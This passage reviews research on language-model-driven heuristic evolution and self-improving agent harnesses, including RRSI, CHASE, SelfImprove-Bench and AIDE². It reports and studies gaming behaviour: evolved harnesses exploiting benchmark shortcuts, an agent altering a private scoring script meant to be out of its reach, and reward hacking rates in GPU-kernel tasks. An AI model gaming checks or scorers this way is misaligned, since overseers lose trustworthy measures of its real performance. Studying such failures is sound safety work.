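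Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Instance-Specific Heuristic Generation and Selection*, took specialization much further. They found that a single EoH heuristic was about as good as Best Fit over 94,500 varied instances. They therefore divided bin packing into 4,500 subclasses, evolved a heuristic for each, and had a language model choose among them, which reduced the average gap by 6.06%. One EoH run with 800 queries took nearly three hours, so 4,500 runs in sequence would take about 12,800 hours.

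### Robusta: explaining failures to the model

FunSearch gives the language model earlier code but no information about where that code fails. In *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2025), Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues present Robusta, which adds this information. They tested it on routing traffic through a computer network, starting from a heuristic used by Microsoft, which sends small demands along their shortest paths and then routes the large ones optimally.

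A separate analysis program compares this heuristic with the optimal solution and finds regions of the input space where the heuristic does badly. In one region, small demands fill links that a few large demands need. The program also records where the heuristic's choices differ from the optimal ones. A language model turns these differences into suggestions, and a FunSearch-style loop uses the suggestions to evolve a separate heuristic for each region. The new heuristic for the region with a few large demands routes those demands first.

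Karimi and colleagues tested the heuristics from Robusta and FunSearch on 1,500 held-out inputs for a 20-node network. They measured how far each method fell short of the optimum, as a percentage of the original heuristic's worst shortfall. The worst result was 0.5% for Robusta and 14% for FunSearch. The averages were 0.01% and 2.07%, and running times were about the same.

Robusta therefore had no measured loss in average performance. But in related experiments the held-out inputs were hard cases for the original heuristic, and if that was true here, the averages are weak evidence of performance on ordinary traffic. The system needs the optimal solution for comparison, and its analysis is slow on large networks. In use, someone must also either inspect the traffic to choose a heuristic or run several at once.

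A bigger limitation is that the analysis program needs a mathematical model of the heuristic and cannot analyze code written by a language model. Karimi and colleagues therefore searched for hard inputs only once, for Microsoft's heuristic, and reused them throughout. Those inputs might not expose new weaknesses in the evolved heuristics, so 0.5% is the worst result on a fixed sample, and the true worst case may be larger. The gain was also smaller on a larger network. Robusta reduced the worst shortfall 200-fold on the 20-node network, but on a network with 196 nodes, a heuristic evolved on a smaller network reduced it only from 46% to 27%.

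### RAISE: searching for hard instances nearby

RAISE looks for new hard instances as the heuristics change. Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026), in *RAISE*, aim for the heuristic with the best worst case near the tuning set $S$:

$$\min_h\;\max_{i\,:\,d(i,S)\le\varepsilon}c(h,i)$$

$d(i,S)$ is the distance from instance $i$ to the nearest tuning instance. For bin packing, this distance is the average absolute difference between the two instances' item-size distributions. The radius $\varepsilon$ limits how unusual the hard instances can be.

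Every five rounds, RAISE pauses the language model and runs a small evolutionary search against the current best heuristic. The search mixes nine basic shapes, such as mostly small items or two separate peaks, into new item-size distributions. It pulls any that lie too far away back to distance $\varepsilon$, draws an instance from each, and adds the one that the heuristic packs worst to the tuning set. RAISE then rescores all its heuristics and ranks them by their average over the tuning set, because ranking by the single worst instance made the search unstable.

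Liu and colleagues started from five Weibull instances and tested the resulting heuristics on five other distributions and four bin capacities. The table gives the average excess in percent, using the best single heuristic for EoH-S.

| Method | 1,000 items | 5,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Fit | 2.65 | 1.96 | 1.69 |
| EoH | 7.92 | 4.66 | 3.78 |
| EoH-S, one heuristic | 3.09 | 1.82 | 1.47 |
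| RAISE | 2.70 | 1.72 | 1.43 |

RAISE removed most of EoH's losses, but it beats Best Fit by at most about a quarter of a percentage point. EoH and FunSearch had gained more than three points on their own distribution. Liu and colleagues call RAISE competitive on that original distribution but report no scores there, so it is unclear how much of the gain RAISE loses.

Even the small lead may be partly luck. The researchers tried four values of $\varepsilon$ and, for one combination of length and capacity, report an excess of 2.86%, 1.67%, 2.02% and 1.93%, compared with 1.95% for Best Fit. The main results use the value that gave 1.67%, the lowest of the four. If they chose it because of these scores, the test instances served as a second tuning set. For job scheduling and vehicle routing they used only that value, and RAISE beat EoH on four of five average scores, by about 1% or less.

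The extra computation is modest. A run evaluates a heuristic on an instance about 17,880 times, compared with 5,000 for EoH and 128,000 for EoH-S. The language model costs about $1.80 for each of the three methods.

RAISE does not protect against shifts larger than $\varepsilon$ or against changes in several properties at once, such as customers' locations and demands in routing. It draws item sizes from a fixed distribution, so it never tests sequences in which items gradually get larger. It varies the number of items by at most 10%, which may explain why Best Fit still performed slightly better on sequences of 1,000 items.

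## Agents that rewrite their own harness

FunSearch and EoH evolve one function at a time, but language models can also rewrite much larger programs, including the ones that run AI agents. An agent consists of a language model and a harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. The harness determines what the model sees at each step, which commands it can run, what happens to old messages when a conversation gets too long, and when a task counts as finished. Engineers normally improve a harness by reading records of failed tasks and changing the code. In harness evolution, a language model does this instead, while the weights of the model that does the tasks stay fixed.

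### How harness evolution works

Most methods repeat four steps:

1. Run the agent on every task in the tuning set and record what it does.
2. Give the records and scores to a proposer, a language model that looks for the causes of the failures.
3. Have the proposer write one or more edited versions of the harness.
4. Run each version on the same tasks and keep the best scorer.

In symbols, write $H_t$ for the harness in round $t$, $\mathcal C_t$ for the edited versions, and $r_{ij}(H)$ for the result of attempt $j$ at task $i$, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. With $n$ tasks and $k$ attempts at each,

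$$\hat S(H)=\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}r_{ij}(H),\qquad H_{t+1}=\arg\max_{H\in\mathcal C_t\cup\{H_t\}}\hat S(H)$$

Solver tuning uses the same rule with costs in place of scores, so lucky selection and adaptive reuse can also occur in harness evolution, which is probably more exposed to them. Unlike a setting of Clasp, a harness can contain any text or code, including the answer to a particular task. Tuning sets are also small, because agents are expensive to run. Terminal-Bench 2.1, a popular benchmark of command-line work, has only 89 tasks.

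Researchers have tried the method on agents for coding, office work, games and, with AIDE², research. In most versions, the proposer runs on a separate harness that never changes, so improving the agent does not improve the proposer.

### The split test on Terminal-Bench

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* that earlier studies usually evolved and scored each harness on the same benchmark tasks. To see what carries over to new tasks, they split Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 tasks for tuning, 10 for choosing among the resulting harnesses, and 34 held-out tasks. They ran a method called Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE) for five rounds, starting from a minimal harness whose only tool was a command line. They switched off AHE's usual search for harnesses that other people have tuned for the benchmark. The table shows the percentage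 of held-out tasks that each model solved in a single attempt, averaged over two runs.

| Model | Initial harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3 | 64.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4 | 53.0 |
| Average | 63.2 | 63.2 |

Doubling the number of rounds did not help Claude Opus 4.6, which then scored 63.0%.

However, 34 tasks are too few to detect small differences, and each task is worth 2.9 points. Suppose luck alone makes one attempt in ten come out differently under two equally good harnesses. With two runs of 34 tasks, the standard error of the difference is then 3.8 points for one model and 2.2 points for the average over three models. A true gain of 3 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

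Wang and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that harness evolution is prone to severe overfitting. When they evolved and tested harnesses on all 89 tasks, the average score for a single attempt rose from 67.6% to 69.7%. That gain was only about 2 points, and the split test was too small to detect a loss of that size. The results are better evidence that this method produced little improvement on Terminal-Bench than that a large gain disappeared.

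The edits were mostly sensible. The proposer added instructions to produce output early and to copy fragile files before changing them, along with code that stopped the agent from finishing while required files were missing. But some hard tasks stayed unsolved, mostly because they needed expert reasoning that no change to the harness could supply.

### The same budget spent on repeated attempts

An agent can also score higher by trying a task several times, so Wang and colleagues gave every method a budget of five attempts per task. The middle column of the table below applies when the agent has no tests to check its work, so it submits either the attempt it judges best or its last one. The right-hand column applies when tests are available, and a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passes. All figures are percentages averaged over the three models.

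| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the initial harness | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution across all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| A separately evolved harness for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Plain repeated sampling beat harness evolution by 4.9 points without tests and by 3.0 with them. Without tests, the agent did slightly worse with one harness evolved for all tasks than in a single attempt with the initial harness. GPT-5.4 lost 5.6 points, probably because the proposer's only feedback was the model's assessment of its own work.

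Repeated sampling is the right benchmark for an evolved harness until that harness shows a gain on new tasks, and the harnesses in the split test showed no sign of one. The comparison would undervalue a harness that did show such a gain, because repeated sampling uses five times the compute on every future task, whereas a harness evolved once can be used thousands of times.

### Large gains on long games

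The same researchers found much larger gains when they evolved a separate harness for each game in ARC-AGI-3, a set of long visual games whose rules and goals the agent has to discover. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how few actions it needs compared with people. On the 25 public games, with at most 2,000 actions each, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness, 59.3 when it could keep notes, and 77.5 when it could also write tools and other parts of the harness. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2 in the same three settings.

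One game shows why tools helped. The agent had to match symbols that could be rotated or mirrored. With notes alone, GPT-5.6 Terra misread the symbols, tried one combination after another, and cleared one of the six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could write tools, it wrote short programs that read the pixels exactly and compared the symbols in every orientation. It then cleared all six levels in 256 actions.

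Wang and colleagues also tried five games from EdgeBench, in which the agent writes a program that plays the game. Both methods had 12 hours, including time spent changing the harness. Evolving the harness raised the average best score from 48.3 to 54.7 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4. It helped in seven of the ten pairings of model and game.

These results do not show that the harnesses transfer to other games, because the researchers scored each agent on the game it had adapted to. But a harness only needs to work on one game if the goal is to win that game, just as FunSearch's cap set did not have to solve other problems. The ARC-AGI-3 comparison also somewhat favors the evolved harnesses, because only moves in the game count toward the score and the budget, so an agent can run its own tools without limit.

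### RRSI: limits on what the search can change and keep

If harness evolution overfits, an obvious remedy is a more cautious search. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) does this with rules based on regularization, the practice of limiting a machine-learning model's complexity so that it fits less noise. The rules allow changes to any part of the harness, but restrict how many the proposer can make at once and which ones the search keeps.

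A shrinking edit budget limits how many separate edits one candidate can contain. In round $t$ of $T$, the limit is

$$b_t=b_{\min}+(b_{\max}-b_{\min})\cdot\tfrac12\big(1+\cos(\pi t/T)\big)$$

rounded to a whole number. In a coding run of 20 rounds, it falls from four edits to one. Early candidates can therefore combine several changes that work together, while late ones test a single change whose effect is easier to identify. The proposer also sees a record of every earlier edit, with its purpose and its effect on score and cost. If three rounds bring no real progress, one of the two candidates in each round must try a part of the harness that no edit has yet touched.

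Before any candidate runs, a second language model checks the changed code for leakage and rejects edits that contain task names, answers or other content specific to the tuning benchmark. Screening first keeps leaking candidates from getting high scores that later rounds would build on. In the coding run, the screen rejected only one of 38 candidates outright, for a mislabeled edit, so the screen may have mattered less there than the other rules.

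The noise band $\delta$ comes from running the unchanged harness repeatedly and measuring how much its score varies. For Terminal-Bench, with two attempts at each of the 89 tasks, the band was three successes out of 178, or 1.7 points. A new harness $H'$ must satisfy

$$\hat S(H')\ge S^*-\delta$$

where $S^*$ is the best score so far. This stops the search from sliding downhill through a series of losses that each look like noise. The band does not widen as the search tries more candidates, however, whereas statistical acceptance tests can correct for the number of comparisons.

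For gains larger than the noise band, a cost rule limits the extra text, measured in tokens, that the model may process. With $\Delta S$ for the gain and $\Delta C$ for the relative increase in tokens, a candidate must satisfy

$$\Delta C\le\beta_0+\beta_1\Delta S$$

In the coding run, this allowed 10% more tokens plus 25% for each extra success. An early candidate with seven extra successes could use up to 185% more tokens, and the search accepted it with an increase of 130%. Another candidate had three extra successes and used 26% more tokens. The search rejected it because a gain of three is within the noise band and didn't count. A candidate whose gain falls within the band generally has to save tokens or introduce a new kind of component to be accepted.

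Finally, if edits to a component have brought no measured gain in the last four or five rounds, the proposer is told to prune what they added.

### What RRSI gained on and off its tuning set

Xia and colleagues compared RRSI with four methods that lack these rules: Meta-Harness, HarnessX, TTHE and AHE. All started from the same harness, used Claude Opus 4.8 and had the same number of candidates. The researchers evolved harnesses on 120 tasks from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work, and held out 40 others. They then ran the finished harnesses on three benchmarks of other professional work. The table shows the scores, including those for versions of RRSI without some or all of the rules.

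| Harness | Tuning tasks | Held-out legal tasks | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |
| RRSI without proposal rules | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 |
| RRSI without acceptance rules | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 |
| RRSI without either | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 |

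The four older methods kept most of their gains on held-out legal tasks. Meta-Harness had the lowest transfer ratio, 0.64, and the other three were above 0.9. Judged only on an ordinary held-out split, all four would have seemed to work well. But on the other benchmarks, only Meta-Harness still had a gain, of less than a point. The main problem was therefore distribution shift, which more legal tasks would probably not have fixed.

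The code shows what went wrong. Meta-Harness added a 730-word working method that closely followed the legal benchmark's grading scheme. TTHE added about 8,500 words of instructions that the model had to read on every task, including roughly 1,000 on marking up legal documents. Neither harness contained task names, so a simple search for leaked content would have found nothing. RRSI kept only four edits from 32 tested candidates. These edits made the agent check its work for gaps before finishing and read back the files it had written, which is useful in almost any office job.

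Removing rules raised the tuning score and lowered the scores on other benchmarks. The acceptance rules mattered more than the proposal rules. Xia and colleagues removed the rules in groups, so the experiment cannot show whether the noise band, the cost rule or another single rule was responsible.

RRSI also improved results in other fields. After tuning on Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 6.0 points there and 1.8 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software. Tuning on one set of engineering design problems raised scores by 4.9 points on that set and 4.3 on another. A second search in each field gave similar scores, which makes it less likely that the gains came from one lucky run. The average on the three office-work benchmarks was 43.7 in the second search, compared with 43.6 in the first.

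The coding gains transferred less well. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, RRSI gained 14.1 points on Terminal-Bench, the tuning benchmark, but only 2.2 on SWE-bench Verified, a ratio of 0.16. The initial harness already scored 77% on SWE-bench Verified, so it had less room to improve, but the gain on Terminal-Bench still did not predict the gain there well.

Extra computation may also explain part of the improvement. On legal tasks, the RRSI harness used 2.42 million tokens per attempt, compared with 1.56 million for the initial harness and 3.80 million for the harness evolved without any of the rules. RRSI is the most efficient of the evolved harnesses, but Xia and colleagues did not test whether the initial harness could do as well if it used the extra tokens for repeated attempts.

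### SelfImprove-Bench: from new instances to new abilities

A comparison of two benchmarks mixes several changes at once, such as new instructions, tools, difficulty and graders. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SelfImprove-Bench*, separated some of these by testing agents on games. They chose two games for each of three abilities:

- Planning: Farm, about running a farm for profit, and Combat, a series of card battles.
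- Reasoning: Sweepmine, a version of Minesweeper, and Hero, a text adventure with hidden rules.
- Exploration: MC, a browser version of Minecraft, and Astray, a maze.

Agents practiced each game with each of three methods, giving 18 pairings of method and game. ACE builds up a playbook of written advice. AHE edits prompts, tools and code. HyperAgents uses an improver that can edit the agent's entire code, including the improver itself. After practice, the researchers tested the agents on new instances of the same difficulty, harder instances of the same game, and the other game that tests the same ability. The counts below come from their published scores.

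| Test | Improved | Unchanged | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instances | 16 | 0 | 2 |
| Harder instances | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| Other game, same ability | 9 | 2 | 7 |

If practice had no effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, about nine pairings would improve. The chance of sixteen or more improving would be less than one in a thousand, though the pairings are not fully independent because they share games and methods. Practice clearly helped on new instances and probably helped on harder ones. For the other game, the number of pairings that improved is about what chance would produce.

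When the agents replayed tasks they had already seen, they did worse than before practice in 8 of the 18 pairings. If memorized answers had caused most of the gains, the replays should have shown the biggest improvements.

Combat was the clearest success. HyperAgents' score rose from 0.597 to 1.433 on new instances and from 0.233 to 1.314 on harder ones, where a score of 1 matches a reference search program. AHE made similar gains. Both had written code that searches through possible card plays, which works at any difficulty. ACE could only write advice, and its score on harder instances rose from 0.227 to 0.385.

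The variety of practice tasks mattered too. When HyperAgents practiced on a single instance of Combat, it scored only 0.772 on new instances. But adding easier and harder instances to the practice set did not help on hard Combat tasks. HyperAgents scored 1.195 on them, compared with 1.314 after practicing at medium difficulty alone.

Transfer between games was uneven. Practice on Hero helped all three methods on Sweepmine, while practice on Sweepmine slightly hurt all three on Hero. Practice on Combat helped HyperAgents on Farm more than practice on Farm did. Xu and colleagues also tested HyperAgents on games that test a different ability, and it improved in five of eight cases. Some of these differences may be noise, since the tests on MC and Astray, for example, used only five fixed tasks per game.

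### Why the benchmark's index can mislead

The raw scores are easier to interpret than the benchmark's own measure, the Headroom-Closed Index. It divides an agent's gain by the distance between its starting score and a reference score:

$$\text{HCI}=\frac{s_{\text{after}}-s_{\text{before}}}{s_{\text{reference}}-s_{\text{before}}}$$

This index is useful when the starting score is well below the reference. When the two are close, the denominator is tiny, so a small change in score produces a very large index. On replayed MC tasks, AHE's score fell from 0.903 to 0.728, and the index is −179%. On harder MC tasks, AHE's score fell further, from 1.0 to 0.6, but the index is undefined because AHE started at the reference score and the denominator is zero. Averaging the index would give great weight to the smaller loss and ignore the larger one.

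The choice of reference also affects the results. The published percentages for new instances of Farm and Combat imply that the reference is HyperAgents' own final score, so HyperAgents gets 100% on both games by definition. On Sweepmine, the reference is a perfect score, and AHE's result counts as only 34% despite a large improvement. These percentages therefore don't show whether one method learned Farm better than another learned Sweepmine.

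### Whether the agents improved their improver

Xu and colleagues also classified the 915 changes that survived to the end of the main experiment. About 88% affected prompts or memory, 12% affected the rest of the harness, and none affected the improver, although HyperAgents could rewrite its own.

A follow-up experiment on Combat applied HyperAgents' method to a different harness and explicitly allowed the improver to change. Changes to the improver made up 20% to 45% of those kept. With a DeepSeek model, the final agent scored 1.326, compared with 1.207 when the improver stayed fixed. This comparison matters most for recursive self-improvement, but it is a single result on one game. The original HyperAgents had scored 1.433 with an unchanged improver, though it started from a different harness.

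### Shortcuts that a whole benchmark shares

A held-out split can miss overfitting even when it is large and nobody has used it for selection, because all the tasks in a benchmark usually share a protocol for presenting them, such as file names, folder layout and the format of search results. A harness that exploits a regularity in that protocol can exploit it in the held-out tasks too.

*Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2026) gives an example from OfficeQA, a benchmark whose questions concern old US Treasury bulletins. In the bulletins, 95% of the lines that state a unit, such as "in millions of dollars", come immediately before a table. If a harness includes a rule to look for units there, the model will do well on every question in the benchmark but may fail on documents with a different layout. The rule is hard to screen out because it contains no answers or task names and could pass for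 good general advice.

Their method, CHASE, therefore changes the protocol while keeping the questions, answers and documents the same. After each round of evolution, a second agent, the challenger, looks for a change that removes as much of the new harness's advantage as possible. If $R(H)$ is the score of harness $H$ under the normal protocol and $R_b(H)$ its score under changed protocol $b$, the lost gain is

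$$\Delta_b(H)=\big[R(H)-R(H_0)\big]-\big[R_b(H)-R_b(H_0)\big]$$

CHASE compares each score with that of the initial harness $H_0$ because a new format may make the task harder for every harness. It uses automatic checks to confirm that the change preserves the tasks' meaning, and confirms the loss on fresh questions. It then adds the change to an archive. Later harnesses must lose no more than a set amount (5 points on OfficeQA) under any archived change.

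In the first OfficeQA round, the evolved harness led the initial one by 8.2 points on 49 tuning questions. To test whether it relied on where units and notes usually appear, the challenger changed the format of the search results. The evolved harness then trailed by 5.1 points. CHASE rejected it and later accepted a harness that led by 4.1 points and met the limit.

Zhu and colleagues also built Syn-Ledger, a set of artificial bookkeeping tasks with known shortcuts, so they could remove the shortcuts and measure what was left. The table gives the percentage of 208 held-out tasks solved. HarnessEvolve, a rival method, checks its edits on held-out tasks under the normal protocol.

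| Harness | Shortcuts present | Shortcuts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 81.9 | 15.2 |
| HarnessEvolve | 93.6 | 18.3 |
| CHASE | 87.2 | 38.3 |

HarnessEvolve gained 11.7 points on held-out tasks but only 3.0 without the shortcuts, which may be noise. CHASE gained less than HarnessEvolve under the normal protocol, but it gained 23.1 points without the shortcuts. The initial harness's score also fell sharply without them, so the model was already using them before any evolution. The researchers designed these shortcuts to be strong, so the result is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

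On real benchmarks, the effect was much smaller and less certain. CHASE scored 68.9% on 76 held-out OfficeQA questions, compared with 68.0% for the initial harness and 69.3% for HarnessEvolve. Under the changed protocol, CHASE scored 68.0% and HarnessEvolve 67.1%. On SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, the change cut HarnessEvolve's gain from 8.6 to 3.8 points and CHASE's from 11.4 to 10.5. But that test used 21 tasks with five attempts each, so HarnessEvolve's loss equals five of the 105 attempts.

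CHASE also comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose that applying $K$ of the archived changes one after another would remove every shortcut. Let $\Gamma$ be the largest loss under any single change, and let $\rho$ be the most that combining two changes can add to the sum of their separate losses. The loss on a benchmark without shortcuts is then at most

$$K\,\Gamma+(K-1)\rho$$

plus an allowance for sampling error. With 76 questions and two protocols, that allowance is about 68 points at 95% confidence, even when $K$ is 1. The guarantee would need a far larger test to be of practical use. It also assumes that the archive contains the right changes, and a challenger can find only the kinds of shortcut it thinks to look for.

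### Fixed filters and mixed benchmarks

A simpler defense is to allow only general edits. In *Harness Compass*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reject any edit that mentions a particular task or responds to words found only in certain tasks. Their method raised GPT-5.4's score on SWE-bench Verified from 54% to 66% in five rounds, and they report that the harness also worked on held-out tasks and with other models. But when Zhu and colleagues used the same filter on OfficeQA, the evolved harness scored 64.0%, below the initial 68.0%. The filter was designed for coding, and the difference is within the margin of error. Still, such a filter would have trouble catching a rule like "look above the table for the unit", because the rule mentions no task.

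Such rules are less rewarding when a harness evolves on several benchmarks at once, because a shortcut that works in one benchmark is unlikely to work in the others. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) gave the agent 12 tasks from each of five benchmarks in every round, covering areas such as coding, banking and office documents. The agent started with a 49-line harness. After each round, the same model read the records of those tasks and edited the harness it was running on, so each change also affected how it made the next one.

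This design avoided two other sources of overfitting. Every round used new tasks, so the agent never tuned its harness on the same task twice. The system also kept every new version that passed basic engineering checks, regardless of its score, so no version could be accepted because of a lucky score.

After five rounds, the average score on held-out tasks from the five benchmarks had risen by 5.3 points for GLM-5.3 and 5.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This put them level with Claude Code and Codex, harnesses built by professional engineers. Two more runs with GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly the same result. Of the weaker models, GLM-5.3-Flash gained 1.9 points, which could be chance, and GPT-5.6 Luna ended below its starting score. The system didn't test whether each new version scored higher, so nothing stopped a harness from getting worse.

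On five benchmarks not used in the evolution, GPT-5.6 Sol's harness gained about 12.5 points on average. Most of that came from BrowseComp-Plus, a test of long information searches, while scores on the other four changed little. The original 49-line harness had no way to shorten long outputs or old messages. Evolution added one, which probably explains much of the gain on long searches. The improvement is real, but it fixed a basic weakness in a very simple harness, so it provides little evidence of how much a well-built one could gain.

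## AIDE²: a research agent that improved itself

Weco AI, a company that builds AI research agents, developed AIDE², a system that rewrites a research agent's harness. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight days of automatic rewriting produced an agent that matched or beat the one Weco's engineers had developed over two years on four outside benchmarks. This is the strongest reported case of a self-improving system whose gains carried over to new tasks.

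Weco has a stake in the result. All five authors work there, including Jiang, its chief executive. The company sells a platform that improves customers' code through a similar cycle of edits and tests, according to the page for Jiang's talk *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research*. However, the paper reports some unflattering findings, including an inconclusive answer to its most important question.

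### Two loops and two scores

In the inner loop, a research agent works on a task, which consists of a program and a way to score it. The agent repeatedly edits the program, runs it and checks the score until it has spent a fixed dollar budget, which covers both the language model's tokens and running the programs. It then submits one solution of its choice. The score it sees along the way is the public score. Its final solution also gets a private score, on data that the agent never sees.

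In the outer loop, a second agent, the improver, rewrites the research agent. It reads the earlier versions and their grades, then edits the code of the best one. The new version works through a fixed set of tasks, several times each, and its grade is the average private score of the solutions it hands in:

$$g(a)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r^{\text{priv}}_t(\hat x_t)$$

Here $\hat x_t$ is the solution that agent $a$ submits for task $t$, and $T$ is the number of tasks. The loop accepts a rewrite only if its grade is the highest so far.

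The private data are hidden from the agent that does the tasks, but the outer loop uses them to decide which versions of the agent to keep. This makes them a tuning set for the outer loop, so a held-out set has to come from other data.

The tasks belong to three families. In machine-learning engineering, the agent trains a model to do well on some measure. In heuristic algorithm engineering, it solves combinatorial problems like those in programming contests. In harness engineering, it improves the prompts, memory and feedback of another agent. This work is close to the improver's own job.

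The first research agent was a stripped-down version of AIDE, an earlier Weco agent. It kept a tree of candidate programs and always worked on the one with the highest score. The improver was AIDEhuman, which Weco's engineers built and the company uses in production. Testing a rewrite cost far more than writing it, so the research agents ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, while AIDEhuman ran on Claude Opus 4.7.

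### The main run

The main run lasted eight days and tried 99 rewrites. It accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. AIDEhuman scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two repeat runs accepted two and four rewrites.

The seven acceptances alone are weak evidence for the sustained trend that Srikanth and colleagues see in them. Chen and colleagues calculate that a loop testing 99 rewrites would accept 4.2 of them on average even if none were any better. The three AIDE² runs averaged 4.3 acceptances. Luck alone would produce seven or more in about one run in nine.

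Luck alone would raise the grade by about 2.5 standard errors, so it could explain the whole rise of 0.075 only if the standard error were about 0.03. The paper does not give the standard error, though it treats differences of up to 0.007 as well within the noise. Most of the rise is probably real, but only testing on new tasks can confirm this.

### Results on four outside benchmarks

Srikanth and colleagues tested the initial agent (AIDEhuman) and two evolved agents (AIDE47 and AIDE85, named after the steps that produced them) on four benchmarks. ALE-Bench consists of programming-contest problems, scored by contest performance rating. MLE-Bench consists of machine-learning competitions, scored by the agent's percentile among competitors. In FML-Bench, the agent has to improve real research code. These three benchmarks resemble task families from the selection benchmark but share no tasks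 with it. The fourth, WeatherBench 2, is of a kind the loop never used. The agent has to improve the numerical core of a physics-based weather model, and the score is the gain in forecast skill. The table gives each average with its standard error.

| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | WeatherBench 2 | FML-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
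| AIDE47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| AIDE85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| AIDEhuman | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

Both evolved agents beat the initial agent on every benchmark by more than two and a half standard errors. On the weather task, both found the same kind of change to the model's numerics in all three runs, while the initial agent and AIDEhuman each found something comparable in at most one run.

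AIDE85, the last agent, was clearly better than AIDE47 only on ALE-Bench, so the last two accepted rewrites brought a measurable gain on one of the four benchmarks. AIDE47 was slightly ahead on MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2, though both differences are within the margin of error.

An ordinary transfer ratio means little here because each benchmark has its own scale, but AIDEhuman's lead over the initial agent can serve as a rough common unit. AIDE85's gain was 1.6 times that lead on the selection tasks, 1.5 times on MLE-Bench and 1.1 times on FML-Bench, so much of the advantage carried over. The other two benchmarks can't be compared this way because AIDEhuman had no reliable lead on them.

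The comparison with AIDEhuman is less impressive because AIDE85's largest clear win was on ALE-Bench, where AIDEhuman did no better than the initial agent. Two years of engineering had apparently not helped with that kind of task. The evidence that AIDEhuman is a strong agent comes from FML-Bench, where it outscored six other agents, including Weco's original AIDE. AIDE85 led it there by only 0.3 points, far less than the margin of error.

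A second limitation is that both evolved agents come from the same run. The paper gives no outside results for the final agents of the two repeat runs, so it is unclear how reliably the method produces agents whose gains carry over.

### What changed in the code

AIDE85 differs from the initial agent mainly in how it searches and what it puts in its prompts. The initial agent kept refining its best candidate, so nearly all its solutions descended from one early draft. AIDE85 labels each draft with one of five strategies, such as "conservative" or "aggressive rewrite". It usually chooses a strategy with a standard rule that favors those that have done well or that it has rarely tried, but in 30% of steps it picks one at random, with better odds for those that have produced high scores. Every five steps, it also continues the best solution so far under a different strategy, which can restart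 a stalled search without discarding good work.

The initial agent's prompts included every earlier candidate and its output, so they grew throughout the run. AIDE85 replaces this history with a short summary and adds up to three recurring error messages if at least 15% of its candidates have crashed. Its prompts were about 7 times shorter than the initial agent's on MLE-Bench and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench.

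Shorter prompts matter because the budget is in dollars, so cheaper steps let an agent take more of them. This may explain much of AIDE85's advantage over AIDEhuman, whose prompts were also several times longer. That advantage nearly vanished on FML-Bench, the only benchmark that limited steps instead of dollars. Some of the gain over the initial agent also came from fixing a defect. The initial agent's prompts were sometimes too long for the language model, which ended five of its FML-Bench runs early.

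Other changes had less effect. One rule was meant to avoid choosing a candidate that had scored well by luck, but it never changed the choice when the researchers replayed it on the outside benchmarks. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge they don't know which parts of the code drive the results and which are leftovers.

AIDE85 contains a patch that stops one task's private scoring script from failing on all its test cases when a single one crashes. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. But the repair also means that AIDE85 and the initial agent were scored slightly differently on that task, so part of the rise from 0.703 to 0.778 may come from the repaired scoring. It also shows that a research agent could alter a scorer that was supposed to be out of its reach. The repair doesn't affect the four outside benchmarks.

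### Less reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising a measured score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. Srikanth and colleagues looked for it in a family of tasks that the loop had not used, which involved writing fast programs for graphics chips. They counted a program as a reward hack if it was faster when timed in isolation but, in a real training run, crashed or lost more than half of its speedup.

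Across 38 cases, the rate was 55% for the initial agent, 39% for both AIDE47 and AIDEhuman, and 32% for AIDE85. The fall from 55% to 32% (21 cases to 12) is probably real, but the difference between AIDE85 and AIDEhuman is only three cases and could easily be chance. *AIDE²* (2026), an account by the consultancy Noqta of a July announcement by Weco, gives somewhat higher rates for the initial agent, AIDE85 and AIDEhuman, but in the same order.

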